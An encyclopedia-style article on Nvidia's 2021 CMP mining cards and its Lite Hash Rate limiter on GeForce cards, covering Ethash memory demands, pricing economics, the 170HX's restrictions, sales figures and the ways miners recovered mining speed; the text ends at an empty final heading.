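# Nvidia's CMP HX mining processors and the Lite Hash Rate limit on GeForce cards

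## Ethereum mining and why Nvidia divided its cards in 2021

Nvidia's Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMP) were graphics cards without display outputs, which the company sold to cryptocurrency miners from 2021. It used the label Lite Hash Rate (LHR) for GeForce gaming cards whose Ethereum mining speed it had deliberately cut by about half. Nvidia introduced both measures during a shortage of graphics cards, when gamers and miners were competing for the same chips. Both relied on the fact that mining Ethereum used a card's memory heavily and left most of the processor idle.

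### How a graphics card mined Ethereum

A cryptocurrency network keeps its record of payments on many computers, with no bank in charge. Ethereum adds new transactions to that record in blocks. Until September 2022, the first miner to solve a numerical puzzle won the right to add a block and a reward in ether, the network's currency. Miners could solve the puzzle only by trial and error, so a graphics card that made twice as many attempts per second earned, on average, twice as much. The number of attempts per second is the card's hash rate, which miners measure in millions per second (MH/s).

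Ethereum's designers wanted people to be able to mine on ordinary computers. Bitcoin mining had already moved to specialised chips, which Ethereum's algorithm, Ethash, discouraged by making memory the bottleneck. *EIP-1057*, a proposal for a successor algorithm, estimated that a specialised chip could have about a twofold advantage over a graphics card on Ethash, compared with a thousandfold advantage on Bitcoin's algorithm. The manufacturer Bitmain released an Ethash chip in 2018 (*Ethereum ECCPoW*, 2021), but graphics cards remained worth buying.

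Ethash works on a large table of pseudorandom data. The table began at 2^30 bytes, a little over 1 GB, and grew by 2^23 bytes (about 8 MB) with every epoch, a period of 30,000 blocks or roughly five days. By epoch 394, at which Nvidia measured the mining cards it announced in February 2021, it had reached about 4.4 GB. In Ethereum's specification, one attempt runs as follows:

1. The card takes a summary of the proposed block and a trial number, and scrambles them with a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable output of fixed length. It copies the result to fill a working value of 128 bytes.
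2. From the working value it calculates a position in the table, and reads the 128 bytes stored there.
3. It mixes those bytes into the working value with some simple arithmetic.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made 64 reads.
5. It compresses the working value, hashes it once more and compares the result with a target. If the result meets the target, the miner has found a block. If not, the card starts again with another trial number.

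Each position depends on the data from earlier reads, so a miner cannot work out in advance which parts of the table an attempt will need. The table is also far too big for the small, fast cache on the processor itself. Nearly every read therefore has to go to the card's main memory, and an attempt moves 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. That sets a ceiling:

hash rate ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory per second. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) lists 1,493 GB/s for the CMP 170HX, a mining card that Nvidia released later in 2021. Dividing by the 8,192 bytes read per hash gives a ceiling of about 182 MH/s. Xing lists a hash rate of 164 MH/s, or 90% of that ceiling. Some shortfall is normal because memory seldom delivers its full rated speed, especially when reads are random.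 The card's 8 MB cache holds less than 0.2% of the table at epoch 394, so it is too small to get around the limit.

Miners knew that the rest of the card mattered little compared with its memory. The RTX 3080, a GeForce card from the generation that Nvidia launched in 2020, mined at 86 MH/s according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060*. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) gives 98 MH/s for the same card at 224 watts, well under its rated 320. The second figure comes from a mining-software company and is for a tuned card, whose owner runs the memory faster than the factory setting and the processor slower to get more ether for less electricity.

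A manufacturer can therefore remove much of a card's arithmetic capacity without slowing its mining, as Nvidia later did with the 170HX. Memory bandwidth is harder to cut on a gaming card, because games need it too. NVIDIA's *Memory Bandwidth*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of a mobile chip drawing a screen of images. The processor could finish its part in about a millisecond, but that would require 12 GB/s from memory, and the chip's memory supplies about 30% of that. The proportions differ on a desktop card, but games still depend on bandwidth, and halving it would make a GeForce card worse for them.

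So a limit that spared gamers had to detect mining and take effect only then. Billy Tallis, commenting under Smith and Cutress's article, pointed out that a chip can easily measure how fast it is running, but working out what a program is for is "an entirely different kind of problem". Tallis also expected the detector to flag some programs that were not mining. Another reader replied that Nvidia had a fairly easy target because Ethash had a distinctive pattern of memory use and the Ethereum network could not change its algorithm without a disruptive split.

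### The boom of 2017 and the shortage of 2020–21

Nvidia had been through a mining boom before. Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, and miners bought graphics cards in large numbers. The fullest account of how this affected Nvidia is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022). According to that document, senior managers wanted to capture the miners' demand while protecting the supply of cards for gamers. The company launched a separate line for large mining operations, and like the 2021 line, it was called CMP.

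Miners bought gaming cards despite the separate line. Nvidia's gaming revenue grew by 52% year on year in the second quarter of its fiscal year 2018, which ended in January 2018, and by 25% in the third. Sales staff, particularly in China, reported that mining was behind much of the demand. Nvidia could not trace which gaming cards went to miners, but it estimated internally that mining was a significant factor in the growth. In its quarterly reports of August and November 2017, Nvidia acknowledged mining as a source of sales for the dedicated cards but did not mention it when explaining the growth in gaming revenue. The SEC found that this misled investors, who wanted to know whether the growth would last. On 6 May 2022 the SEC (2022) announced that Nvidia would pay a $5.5 million penalty over the two reports, without admitting or denying the findings.

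A "crypto-hangover", as Smith and Cutress call it, followed the boom and hurt both Nvidia and its rival AMD. Miners no longer needed their cards, and gamers could buy them second-hand instead of new.

By February 2021 mining was profitable again. Smith and Cutress estimated that an RTX 3090, then the fastest GeForce card, earned about $15 a day. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and shops had little left to sell. Some miners used gaming laptops, according to The Block's *Nvidia unveils new processor chip built specifically for Ethereum mining* (2021).

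It is hard to say how much of the shortage miners caused. 3DTested's *SEC Fines Nvidia $5.5 Million for Insufficient Crypto Disclosures* notes that the pandemic had disrupted production and shipping, and that people stuck at home wanted gaming computers. Before the February launch, the hardware site TechPowerUp quoted Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, as saying that the company could not tell how much of the demand for its new cards came from miners, but did not believe the share was large. Kress added that gaming demand alone probably exceeded supply, and that Nvidia could restart the CMP line if mining demand became meaningful. If Kress was right about gaming demand, cards would have stayed fairly scarce even without miners. But Nvidia had also been unable to trace miners' purchases in 2017, so its belief that their share was small deserves little weight.

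### The announcement of 18 February 2021

Nvidia set out its plan in a blog post a week before it launched the RTX 3060, a mid-range GeForce card with a list price of $329. In the post, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Matt Wuebbling (2021) announced that the new card's drivers would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Nvidia then confirmed to Smith and Cutress that the limit would apply not only under Windows but also under Linux, which most dedicated miners were thought to use.

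The other half of the plan was the new CMP line, which Nvidia's partners would sell to professional miners. Wuebbling presented the lack of display outputs as a benefit because it improved airflow and let miners pack cards more densely. The cards also ran at a lower peak voltage and frequency to save power. Unlike in 2017, Nvidia offered miners their own card and made a gaming card less attractive to them at the same time.

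The stated reason was to "help ensure GeForce GPUs end up in the hands of gamers" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the card's main chip). Wuebbling also said that CMP cards would not reduce the supply for gamers, because their chips did not meet the specifications for GeForce. Several outlets doubted this. DVHardware called the claim "a tad optimistic" because the chips came from the same overstretched factories, and TweakTown objected that the cards still used memory and circuit-board parts. Smith and Cutress accepted that some CMP chips might have defective video circuits. Using such rejects would not have reduced the supply of processors for gamers, but the cards would still have needed memory, and Wuebbling's post gave no figures on how many of the chips were rejects.

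### The economics of a deliberately reduced card

Deneckere and McAfee (1996) studied this kind of product in *Damaged Goods*. They observed that manufacturers sometimes damage part of their output on purpose so they can charge different buyers different prices. They found that this can leave everybody better off, since the cheaper version may reach people who would otherwise buy nothing.

In *Pricing Damaged Goods*, McAfee (2007) worked out when it pays to sell a reduced version of a product alongside the full one. Let *v* be what a buyer would pay for the full product, λ(*v*) what the same buyer would pay for the reduced one, and *c* the cost of making either. Selling both is profitable if the ratio (λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, around the price the seller would charge for the full product alone. The reduction therefore has to remove a larger fraction of the value for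 the buyers who would pay the most. A reduction that removes the same fraction for everyone is never profitable. McAfee's best example is the cheap air fare that requires a Saturday night away, which is a nuisance to business travellers but hardly matters to people on holiday.

Halving the Ethereum hash rate fits this description closely, because it halves a miner's income from the card without affecting gamers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a gamer will pay $400 for a card and a miner $1,000. If Nvidia sells an unrestricted gaming card at $400, no miner will pay more than that for an equally fast mining card. If the limit reduces the gaming card's value to the miner to $500, the miner still gains $100 by buying it at $400, so Nvidia can charge up to $900 for a full-speed mining card before the miner prefers the gaming one. The limit therefore lets Nvidia charge more for mining cards,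 but a 50% cut does not by itself drive miners away from gaming cards when mining is lucrative enough. Smith and Cutress expected this, and thought the shortage would ease only when mining stopped being profitable.

McAfee's model assumes that the seller can make as many units as it likes, but Nvidia could not in 2021. With a fixed supply of parts, a card for a miner could mean one fewer for a gamer, so it is less likely that everyone gains.

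Nvidia built the CMP cards without a monitor socket, which made them almost useless to gamers. A miner leaving the business could therefore sell them only to another miner. Smith and Cutress write that miners give significant weight to resale to gamers, because it keeps their hardware from suddenly losing all its value. Without that resale market, a CMP card was worth less to its buyer than a gaming card of the same speed.

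The same feature helped Nvidia, because cards that gamers could not use would not return to the gaming market after a crash. Used goods compete with new ones, and Grout and Park (2005), in *Competitive planned obsolescence*, refer to the difficulties that second-hand markets create for a seller of durable goods who charges different prices over time. Smith and Cutress saw keeping used mining cards out of the gaming market as perhaps the most important benefit to Nvidia, together with the freedom to charge miners as much as they would pay. The analyst Jon Peddie, in *Nvidia takes steps to protect gaming business*, described the approach as "Pull off the display connectors and call it a mining machine" and thought it a very clever move.

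Nvidia's concern for gamers may still have been sincere. In the SEC's account of 2017, Nvidia's managers pursued both aims at once, and the 2021 plan served both. But the commercial reading explains why Nvidia had something to gain from mining cards that nobody could later use for games, which the official reason does not.

### Driver, firmware and on-chip settings

A manufacturer can limit a graphics card at several layers, and the layer largely determines how easily an owner can undo the limit. The driver is software on the host computer that lets programs use the card. Owners install it themselves and can usually choose an older version. Firmware is low-level software that the card stores and runs itself, including the start-up code known as the video BIOS. Owners can sometimes replace it, but the manufacturer can build the card to reject firmware that lacks the company's digital signature.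 The manufacturer can also use permanent settings on the chip, which the factory typically makes by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon that software cannot restore.

Wuebbling's post mentioned only the drivers. Smith and Cutress explained that Nvidia had left the cards already on the market alone because their owners had drivers that allowed full-speed mining and could decline to update them. They also warned that the RTX 3060 had a similar weakness, since one altered driver, once circulated, would work on every card of that model.

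## The CMP cards, their restrictions and their sales

Unlike GeForce cards with the Lite Hash Rate limit, the CMP cards mined Ethereum at full speed, but Nvidia left out or slowed functions that miners did not use. Nvidia had made mining cards before, starting with the P106-100 in June 2017, according to Xing. The 2021 CMP line had five models.

### The five models

Nvidia's product page listed the power and hash rate of the first four models at factory settings. The figures for the 170HX are from Xing. Xing also collected 2021 street prices from third-party reports because Nvidia did not publish list prices.

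| Model | Chip | Memory | Power | Hash rate | MH/s per watt | Street price, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30HX | TU116 | 6 GB | 125 W | 26 MH/s | 0.21 | $700–800 |
| 40HX | TU106 | 8 GB | 185 W | 36 MH/s | 0.19 | $600–700 |
| 50HX | TU102 | 10 GB | 250 W | 45 MH/s | 0.18 | $700–900 |
| 90HX | GA102 | 10 GB | 320 W | 86 MH/s | 0.27 | $1,400–1,700 |
| 170HX | GA100 | 8 GB | 250 W | 164 MH/s | 0.66 | $4,000–5,000 |

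The prices are only a rough guide. They put the 30HX above the 40HX, which was faster.

The 90HX was close to an RTX 3080 without display outputs. Both cards use the GA102 chip, and at factory settings both mined at 86 MH/s with a rated power of 320 watts, or 0.27 MH/s per watt. The tuned RTX 3080 that Smith and Cutress describe reached 0.44 MH/s per watt, but a miner could presumably have tuned a 90HX too. A miner who could find an unrestricted RTX 3080 had little reason to prefer the 90HX, because the RTX 3080 mined just as well and the miner could later sell it to a gamer.

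Nvidia built the three cheapest models around chips from Turing, the generation it had launched in 2018. They need between 29% and 49% more electricity than the 90HX for the same hash rate, so they are worth buying only if they cost less per MH/s. But at the midpoints of Xing's prices, the 40HX, 50HX and 90HX all cost about $18 per MH/s, and the 30HX cost $29. Because they use more electricity, the Turing cards would also be the first to lose money if mining income fell.

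The 170HX was by far the most efficient model, but it was expensive at about $27 per MH/s. Matching its speed with 40HX cards would have cost about $3,000 instead of $4,500 and used about 840 watts instead of 250. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the 170HX would have saved about $1.40 a day in electricity and taken three years to recover its extra cost, but Ethereum mining ended a year after the card's launch.

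Nvidia stated that CMP cards would not reduce the supply for gamers. The Turing chips lend this some support, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made them on an older process, while Samsung made the chips for the RTX 30 series. The 90HX used the same Samsung chip as the RTX 3080, so for that model the statement is true only if the chips were rejects.

### How Nvidia restricted the 170HX

The 170HX uses the same GA100 chip as the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre accelerator for AI and scientific computing in 2021. The blogger niconiconi took a 170HX apart in 2023 and reported in *All GB/s without FLOPS* that its circuit board was almost identical to that of the 40 GB A100. Leaked diagrams of the A100's board matched it closely enough to guide the repair of a broken 170HX.

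Nvidia left 70 of the chip's compute units active, about 65% of the A100's 108. By niconiconi's measurements, the card performs 12.5 trillion integer operations per second, or 62.5% of the A100's 20 trillion. Nvidia therefore barely slowed integer arithmetic, the only kind Ethash needs, in the units that remain.

The card performs floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions, far more slowly than the A100. Most AI and scientific software relies on fused multiply-add (FMA), a single instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Neural networks spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which consists almost entirely of these steps. Xing gives the card a theoretical speed of 12.63 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second) for 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). Both Xing and niconiconi measured about 0.39 TFLOPS with FMA, 1/32 of the theoretical speed. During one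 FMA stress test, the card drew only about 60 of its rated 250 watts.

In FP32 the restriction seems to affect only FMA. A program that multiplies and adds in separate instructions reaches about 6.3 TFLOPS. This is half the theoretical speed but roughly the most the chip could do without FMA, since an FMA counts as two operations and a separate multiplication or addition counts as one. The theoretical speed for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use when they need more precision, is also about 6.3 TFLOPS, but niconiconi measured 0.18 TFLOPS with FMA and 0.09 without it. Xing knew of no way to recover the lost speed.

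Nvidia also gave the card only 8 GB of usable memory, or 10 GB in a second version, compared with 40 or 80 GB on the A100. That was plenty for mining. Ethereum's table took up 4.4 GB when Nvidia announced the CMP line, and at its rate of growth it would have taken more than six years to exceed the card's memory.

The 170HX's link to the host computer carries 0.85 GB/s, while the A100's can carry about 32 GB/s. Mining needs very little of this bandwidth, because the computer sends the card a summary of the proposed block and occasionally gets back a winning number. Even copying the table to the card would take about five seconds, and the table changes only once every five days or so. The 170HX also lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between cards, but each mining attempt is independent, so the cards have no data to exchange.

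Nvidia preserved the memory bandwidth. At 1,493 GB/s, it is 96% of the 40 GB A100's. In practice, niconiconi measured up to 1,355 GB/s. At 8,192 bytes per attempt, the measured bandwidth allows 165 MH/s, almost exactly the hash rate that Xing lists.

niconiconi concluded that Nvidia had chosen FMA because slowing it made the card incompatible with most existing software and did not affect mining. In McAfee's terms, the reduction removed nearly all the value for a data-centre customer and none for a miner. Nvidia could therefore sell a GA100 card to miners for less than an A100 with little risk that A100 customers would buy it instead.

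The cards are restricted at more than one level. For example, the link to the host computer has a speed limit that niconiconi traced to either the chip or its firmware, and missing parts on the circuit board separately reduce the link from 16 lanes to four. Restoring the lanes alone would raise its capacity to only about 4 GB/s. niconiconi thought modified firmware was unlikely to get round the limits because the card requires firmware signed by Nvidia. The main restrictions stayed in place until 2026.

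### Using the 170HX for simulation and AI

An owner can avoid the FMA restriction without altering the card by running software that does not use the instruction. niconiconi tried this with FluidX3D, a fluid simulation program. The original version updated 2,276 million points per second, while a version without FMA updated 7,681 million, or 90% of the A100's speed. Fluid simulation suits the card unusually well because it depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

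Most software is harder to adapt. Standard scientific libraries contain hand-written routines built around FMA, and a programmer may not be able to change them. Splitting each FMA into a separate multiply and add also rounds the result twice instead of once, which can make some calculations less accurate.

In 2025 Xing tested whether the same approach, avoiding FMA instructions, would make the 170HX useful for AI. It raised FP32 speed from the restricted 0.39 TFLOPS to about 6.2. Xing then ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, which fits in the card's memory even at 32 bits per parameter. Avoiding FMA sped up prompt processing for compressed versions of the model, which store each parameter in fewer than 16 bits, but not for the 32-bit and 16-bit versions.

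According to Xing's summary, inference (running a trained model) became more than three times as fast at certain precisions. The detailed results give the largest gain in prompt processing as "231% of original rate", or 2.3 times. The difference may come from loose wording, since an increase of 231% would be 3.3 times the original rate and would agree with the summary. Either way, inference sped up much less than the raw FP32 figure would suggest.

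The card also remained much slower than its chip could run. A language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Xing scaled down results from the A100 to estimate the speed of an unrestricted card with 70 compute units. Even without FMA, the 170HX reached only 14–45% of that estimate when processing prompts. When writing, it reached 39–78% across all the tests. The percentages are approximate because Xing did not test an A100 on the same computer.

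Xing attributed the slow prompt processing to the Tensor Cores, which the tests could not use. These circuits multiply matrices and provide most of the A100's speed in AI work, but niconiconi had also found that they seemed to give no benefit on the CMP card. In 16-bit arithmetic, niconiconi measured 42 TFLOPS with a simple benchmark, but Xing got only about 6.3 with PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Much of the card's apparent 16-bit capacity was thus unavailable to ordinary AI programs.

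The 170HX did better on energy efficiency, and in half of Xing's writing tests it produced more tokens per watt than the estimate based on the A100. Xing recommended the card for small models in places without access to data-centre chips, and had in mind mainland China, where US export controls restrict sales of those chips.

### What Nvidia earned from CMP cards

Nvidia counted CMP sales under "OEM and Other", separately from gaming. Nearly all of the line's sales fell in Nvidia's fiscal year 2022, which ran from February 2021 to January 2022. The company's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* and *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* give the revenue for the last three quarters and the full year. The first-quarter figure comes from its *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* and matches the annual total minus the other three quarters.

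| Quarter ended | CMP revenue | Company revenue | CMP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2021 | $155 million | $5,661 million | 2.7% |
| 1 August 2021 | $266 million | $6,507 million | 4.1% |
| 31 October 2021 | $105 million | $7,103 million | 1.5% |
| 30 January 2022 | $24 million | $7,643 million | 0.3% |
| Fiscal 2022 | $550 million | $26,914 million | 2.0% |

In May 2021 Nvidia forecast CMP sales of $400 million for the second quarter, but actual sales were $266 million, a third less. On the next earnings call Nvidia blamed "reduced mining profitability" and said it expected little from CMP in future. Sales fell by 60% in the third quarter, and NBC Chicago reported that Nvidia expected "very negligible" sales in the fourth.

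Lower mining income may explain the missed forecast, but it explains the rest of the decline less well. NBC Chicago noted that digital currencies had soared during 2021 while Nvidia failed to benefit through CMP. The cards' poor resale value and Ethereum's plan to end mining also gave miners reasons to avoid them at any ether price.

CMP sales did not recover in fiscal 2023. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* described revenue from the cards as "nominal" in the first two quarters, and Display Daily's *nvidia releases financials* describes it the same way for the third.

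### Why CMP revenue does not measure mining demand

Miners kept buying GeForce cards, and Nvidia recorded that revenue as gaming. Its annual report listed the cards' ability to mine among the reasons gaming revenue grew 61% in fiscal 2022 (NVIDIA, 2022). The 2017 reports for which the SEC penalised Nvidia had no such disclosure. Nvidia also said it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. By then, nearly all its new current-generation desktop GeForce cards had the Ethereum limit, but they could still mine.

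Gaming brought in $12.46 billion that year. If miners accounted for 4.4% of it, they spent as much on gaming products as on CMP cards. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Closes Out Q4 & FY2021 With Another Round of Record Earnings*, Nvidia roughly estimated that mining had brought in $100–300 million in the quarter before CMP sales began, but called the figure very uncertain. It sold most of its chips to companies that build the finished cards, so it could not see who bought the cards. Even the low end of that range would be four times the CMP revenue of the last quarter of fiscal 2022.

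NVIDIA (2022) announced in August 2022 that its gaming revenue had fallen 44% in one quarter, to $2.04 billion. The drop of about $1.6 billion was nearly three times the CMP revenue for all of fiscal 2022. A loss of demand from miners could account for part of the drop, but so could a decline in gaming after the pandemic, and the total does not separate the two effects.

### How many cards Nvidia sold

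Nvidia did not publish unit sales. Xing estimates that it sold between 463,000 and 640,000 CMP cards in fiscal 2022. Xing divides the $550 million in CMP revenue among the five models in assumed proportions, then divides each model's share by its street price. In one of three scenarios, the 40HX accounts for 25% of revenue, or $137.5 million, which at $650 each is about 212,000 cards.

The estimate is too low because it uses street prices, which include the margins of the card makers and shops, while Nvidia's revenue includes only what it charged those companies. If Nvidia received half the street price, the same method would give 926,000 to 1.28 million cards. Xing acknowledges that the real number was probably much higher.

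The assumed proportions are also doubtful. The scenario with the fewest cards gives the 170HX 30% of revenue, or $165 million. But Nvidia launched that model in September 2021, and all five models together brought in only $129 million in that quarter and the next. Some sales to card makers may have come before the launch, but hardly enough to make this scenario believable. Even Xing's lowest assumption for the 170HX, 10% or $55 million, would be 43% of CMP revenue in those two quarters. If this expensive card had a smaller share, the total number of cards would again be higher.

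"Several hundred thousand" is therefore a reasonable minimum, and the true number could be over a million. There is no good basis for estimating the number of each model.

### The Merge and the used market

Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge, though Xing dates it to 2023. The network now chooses who adds each block from people who have deposited ether as security, so graphics cards can no longer earn anything by mining it. Other currencies still paid for mining, but they were far too small to support all the hardware that had mined Ethereum.

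CMP owners now had to find buyers who wanted a processor without display outputs, and the 170HX's restrictions put off many of those buyers too. In October 2023, niconiconi reported that cards from closed mining farms were selling in China for $400–500, about a tenth of the 2021 price. For general computing, niconiconi instead recommended a mining version of AMD's Radeon VII, which cost about $100, had two-thirds of the 170HX's memory bandwidth and did not restrict 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

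Xing still described the CMP line as "typical electronic waste" in 2025. Until the restrictions were removed in 2026, the 170HX mainly suited buyers who could adapt their own software and whose work fitted in 8 GB of memory.

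## How the Lite Hash Rate limiter worked and how miners got round it

Nvidia needed the GeForce limiter to slow Ethereum mining without affecting other work, whereas on the CMP cards it slowed other kinds of work and left mining unrestricted. Nvidia kept most of the limiter's design secret, so outsiders know about it mainly from a few public statements, tests and the ways it failed.

### Detection and the "secure handshake"

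The limiter checks each program running on the card for traits of Ethash. If it finds them, it cuts the hash rate by about half. Other programs run at full speed.

Nvidia never published the traits that the limiter used to detect mining. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, thought Ethash's distinctive memory use made it easy to tell apart from games and other computing work. The driver apparently also checked the width of the card's link to the host computer, which Smith (2021) mentions in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Miners often attach many cards to one computer through narrow links, while a gaming card normally has a wide one.

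Billy Tallis had expected such a detector to slow some non-mining programs. By May 2021 Smith had not seen this happen on the RTX 3060, and the card ran games as fast as before in tests that TechPowerUp (2021) reported. A rare scientific program that used memory in a similar way might still have triggered the limiter, but there is no documented case.

Nvidia's announcement had mentioned only drivers, but Bryan Del Rizzo, who ran public relations for GeForce, soon added that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". In a tweet quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, he described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware that he said prevented anyone from removing the limiter. According to Smith, the protection relied on digital signatures, which let the card reject altered drivers or firmware. But a signature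 only proves who issued a driver, so the card would accept any driver Nvidia had signed, even one without the limit.

Nvidia did not say which of the three parts detected mining, which one slowed the card, or how closely a program had to resemble Ethash to trigger the limit.

### From the RTX 3060 to the rest of the range

At first the limit applied only to the RTX 3060, which launched with it in February 2021. Nvidia confirmed that it was not slowing cards it had already sold, PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. The magazine thought that slowing cards people had bought for mining would have been unfair and might have had legal consequences.

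On 18 May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, which would ship from late May. Nvidia again exempted cards that customers already owned. Because these three models were first sold without the limit, Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that boxes and shop listings would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR". Smith suspected that the law required a label like this, since Nvidia was selling a slower version of an existing product.

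The RTX 3080 Ti, launched soon afterwards, had the limiter, but Nvidia didn't label it LHR because it never sold a full-speed version. The card mined at 58 MH/s in tests that TechPowerUp reported, about half the speed it later reached without the limit. Nvidia did not limit the RTX 3090. At a list price of $1,500, it took longer to pay for itself than the cheaper cards and was less popular with miners.

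The limited cards quickly replaced the old ones. According to Nvidia, they made up over 80% of shipments of Ampere (RTX 30 series) GeForce chips in the quarter that ended on 1 August 2021. In the following quarter, they made up "nearly all" of the desktop shipments, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*.

### What the limit cost a miner

Suppose a $600 card mines at 50 MH/s and earns $0.08 per MH/s a day before electricity costs. It brings in $4 a day and pays for itself in 150 days. The last column below is based on a power draw of 150 watts at every mining speed, which costs $0.36 a day at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

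| Mining speed | Income a day | Payback before electricity | Payback after electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (50 MH/s) | $4.00 | 150 days | 165 days |
| 70% (35 MH/s) | $2.80 | 214 days | 246 days |
| Half (25 MH/s) | $2.00 | 300 days | 366 days |

A real card would probably use somewhat less power at half speed, which would put its payback time between the last two figures.

The Merge, which ended Ethereum mining on 15 September 2022, made a long payback time riskier. Ignoring electricity costs and assuming constant income, a miner could have bought the full-speed card as late as 18 April 2022 and still recovered the $600, but would have had to buy the half-speed card by 19 November 2021. Miners did not know the exact date of the Merge in advance, but they knew that Ethereum planned to stop using them.

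Mining income was much higher than $0.08 per MH/s a day in the spring of 2021. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), which collects the site's earlier monthly reports, gives nearly $15 a day for cards that mined at about 60 MH/s, or $0.25 per MH/s. At that rate, even the half-speed card in the example would pay for itself in 96 days. But cards sold for far more than their list prices at the time, and Tom's Hardware put the payback time for full-speed cards at about 100 days. Limited cards bought at the same prices would have taken about 200 days. Miners who expected the boom to last might have accepted that.

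### How miners recovered the lost speed

Nvidia itself was responsible for the first and last of the events below. Mining software accounts for the rest.

| Date | Event | Share of full Ethereum speed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a developer driver without the full limit | About 100% (RTX 3060, some configurations) | Driver |
| August 2021 | NBMiner update | 68–70% | Detection, probably |
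| October 2021 | T-Rex mines two currencies at once | About 30%, with the rest of the card earning another currency | Nothing: the rest of the work was not Ethereum mining |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash update | 100% on most models | Not disclosed |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash update for the newest limiter | 90% | Not disclosed |
| October 2022 | Nvidia's new drivers reportedly drop the limit | 100% | Nothing: Nvidia lifted the limit |

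Nvidia released developer driver 470.05 to developers and testers of early Windows versions about two weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale. The hardware sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase discovered that it removed the limit, and PC Invasion reported a resulting speed of nearly 50 MH/s. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, not because anyone had broken the signature checks. The driver had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using it. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 at full speed made a profit of about $5 a day. But the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining farms preferred Linux, and the check on link width still worked. The mistake therefore mostly helped people with one or two cards in an ordinary computer.

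Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that Nvidia restored the limit with driver 466.27, which it required for RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021. These cards also had revised firmware that, according to Smith, refused older drivers without the limit. A simple comparison of version numbers would not have been enough to exclude the March driver, because its number, 470.05, is higher than 466.27. Nvidia did not explain how the check worked. It also could not recall the copies of the March driver that owners of the first RTX 3060 cards had saved.

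In August 2021, an update to the mining program NBMiner raised the mining speed of limited cards from 50% to 68–70% of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). An RTX 3060 Ti could reach up to 41 MH/s. Because the gain came from the mining program, checking the driver and firmware signatures could not prevent it. The limiter may have reacted only to programs that closely resembled ordinary Ethash mining, in which case a program that behaved a little differently could have run faster.

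T-Rex, another mining program, also reached about 70% of full speed. In October it added an option to mine Ethereum and a second currency together, which Tyson (2021) described as using all of the card's theoretical resources. However, only about 30% of the card could go to Ethereum, according to TechSpot's *New software circumvents Nvidia's LHR limiter by dual mining*. An overclocked RTX 3080 Ti mined Ethereum at 35.4 MH/s and a smaller currency called Ergo at 183.3 MH/s. (The two rates are not comparable, because the currencies use different algorithms.) The owner earned about 57% less from Ethereum than by mining it alone at 70% of full speed, so the option paid only if the second currency more than made up the difference.

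### The fake unlocker and the Lapsus$ theft

In February 2022 a GitHub user called Sergey advertised a tool that would supposedly restore full speed by modifying the card's firmware. It also needed a special driver from private servers. Before the release, HotHardware's *That Sketchy NVIDIA RTX LHR Unlocker Tool* listed several warning signs, including a GitHub comment predicting that the tool would be fake. The tool turned out to be malware. Its installer infected PowerShell, a standard part of Windows, and left the limiter intact, according to PC Gamer's *That tool that was supposed to unlock the full hash rate*.

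Days later the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen about a terabyte of data from Nvidia. TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware, and Hash Rate* (2022) reported that the data included source code for drivers and firmware. Lapsus$ demanded a firmware update instead of money. The update was to remove "every lhr limitations" from the whole RTX 30 series, and the group threatened to publish a folder of hardware files if Nvidia refused. On 1 March it also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022).

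The group said it was already selling its own way round the limiter. Sophos, a security company, noted the irony that nobody would have needed to buy this bypass if Nvidia had met the group's demand. In *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*, PC Gamer said it could not confirm that the product existed. Nvidia kept the limiter and, according to Forkast, said it did not expect the theft to disrupt its business.

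### Full speed in 2022

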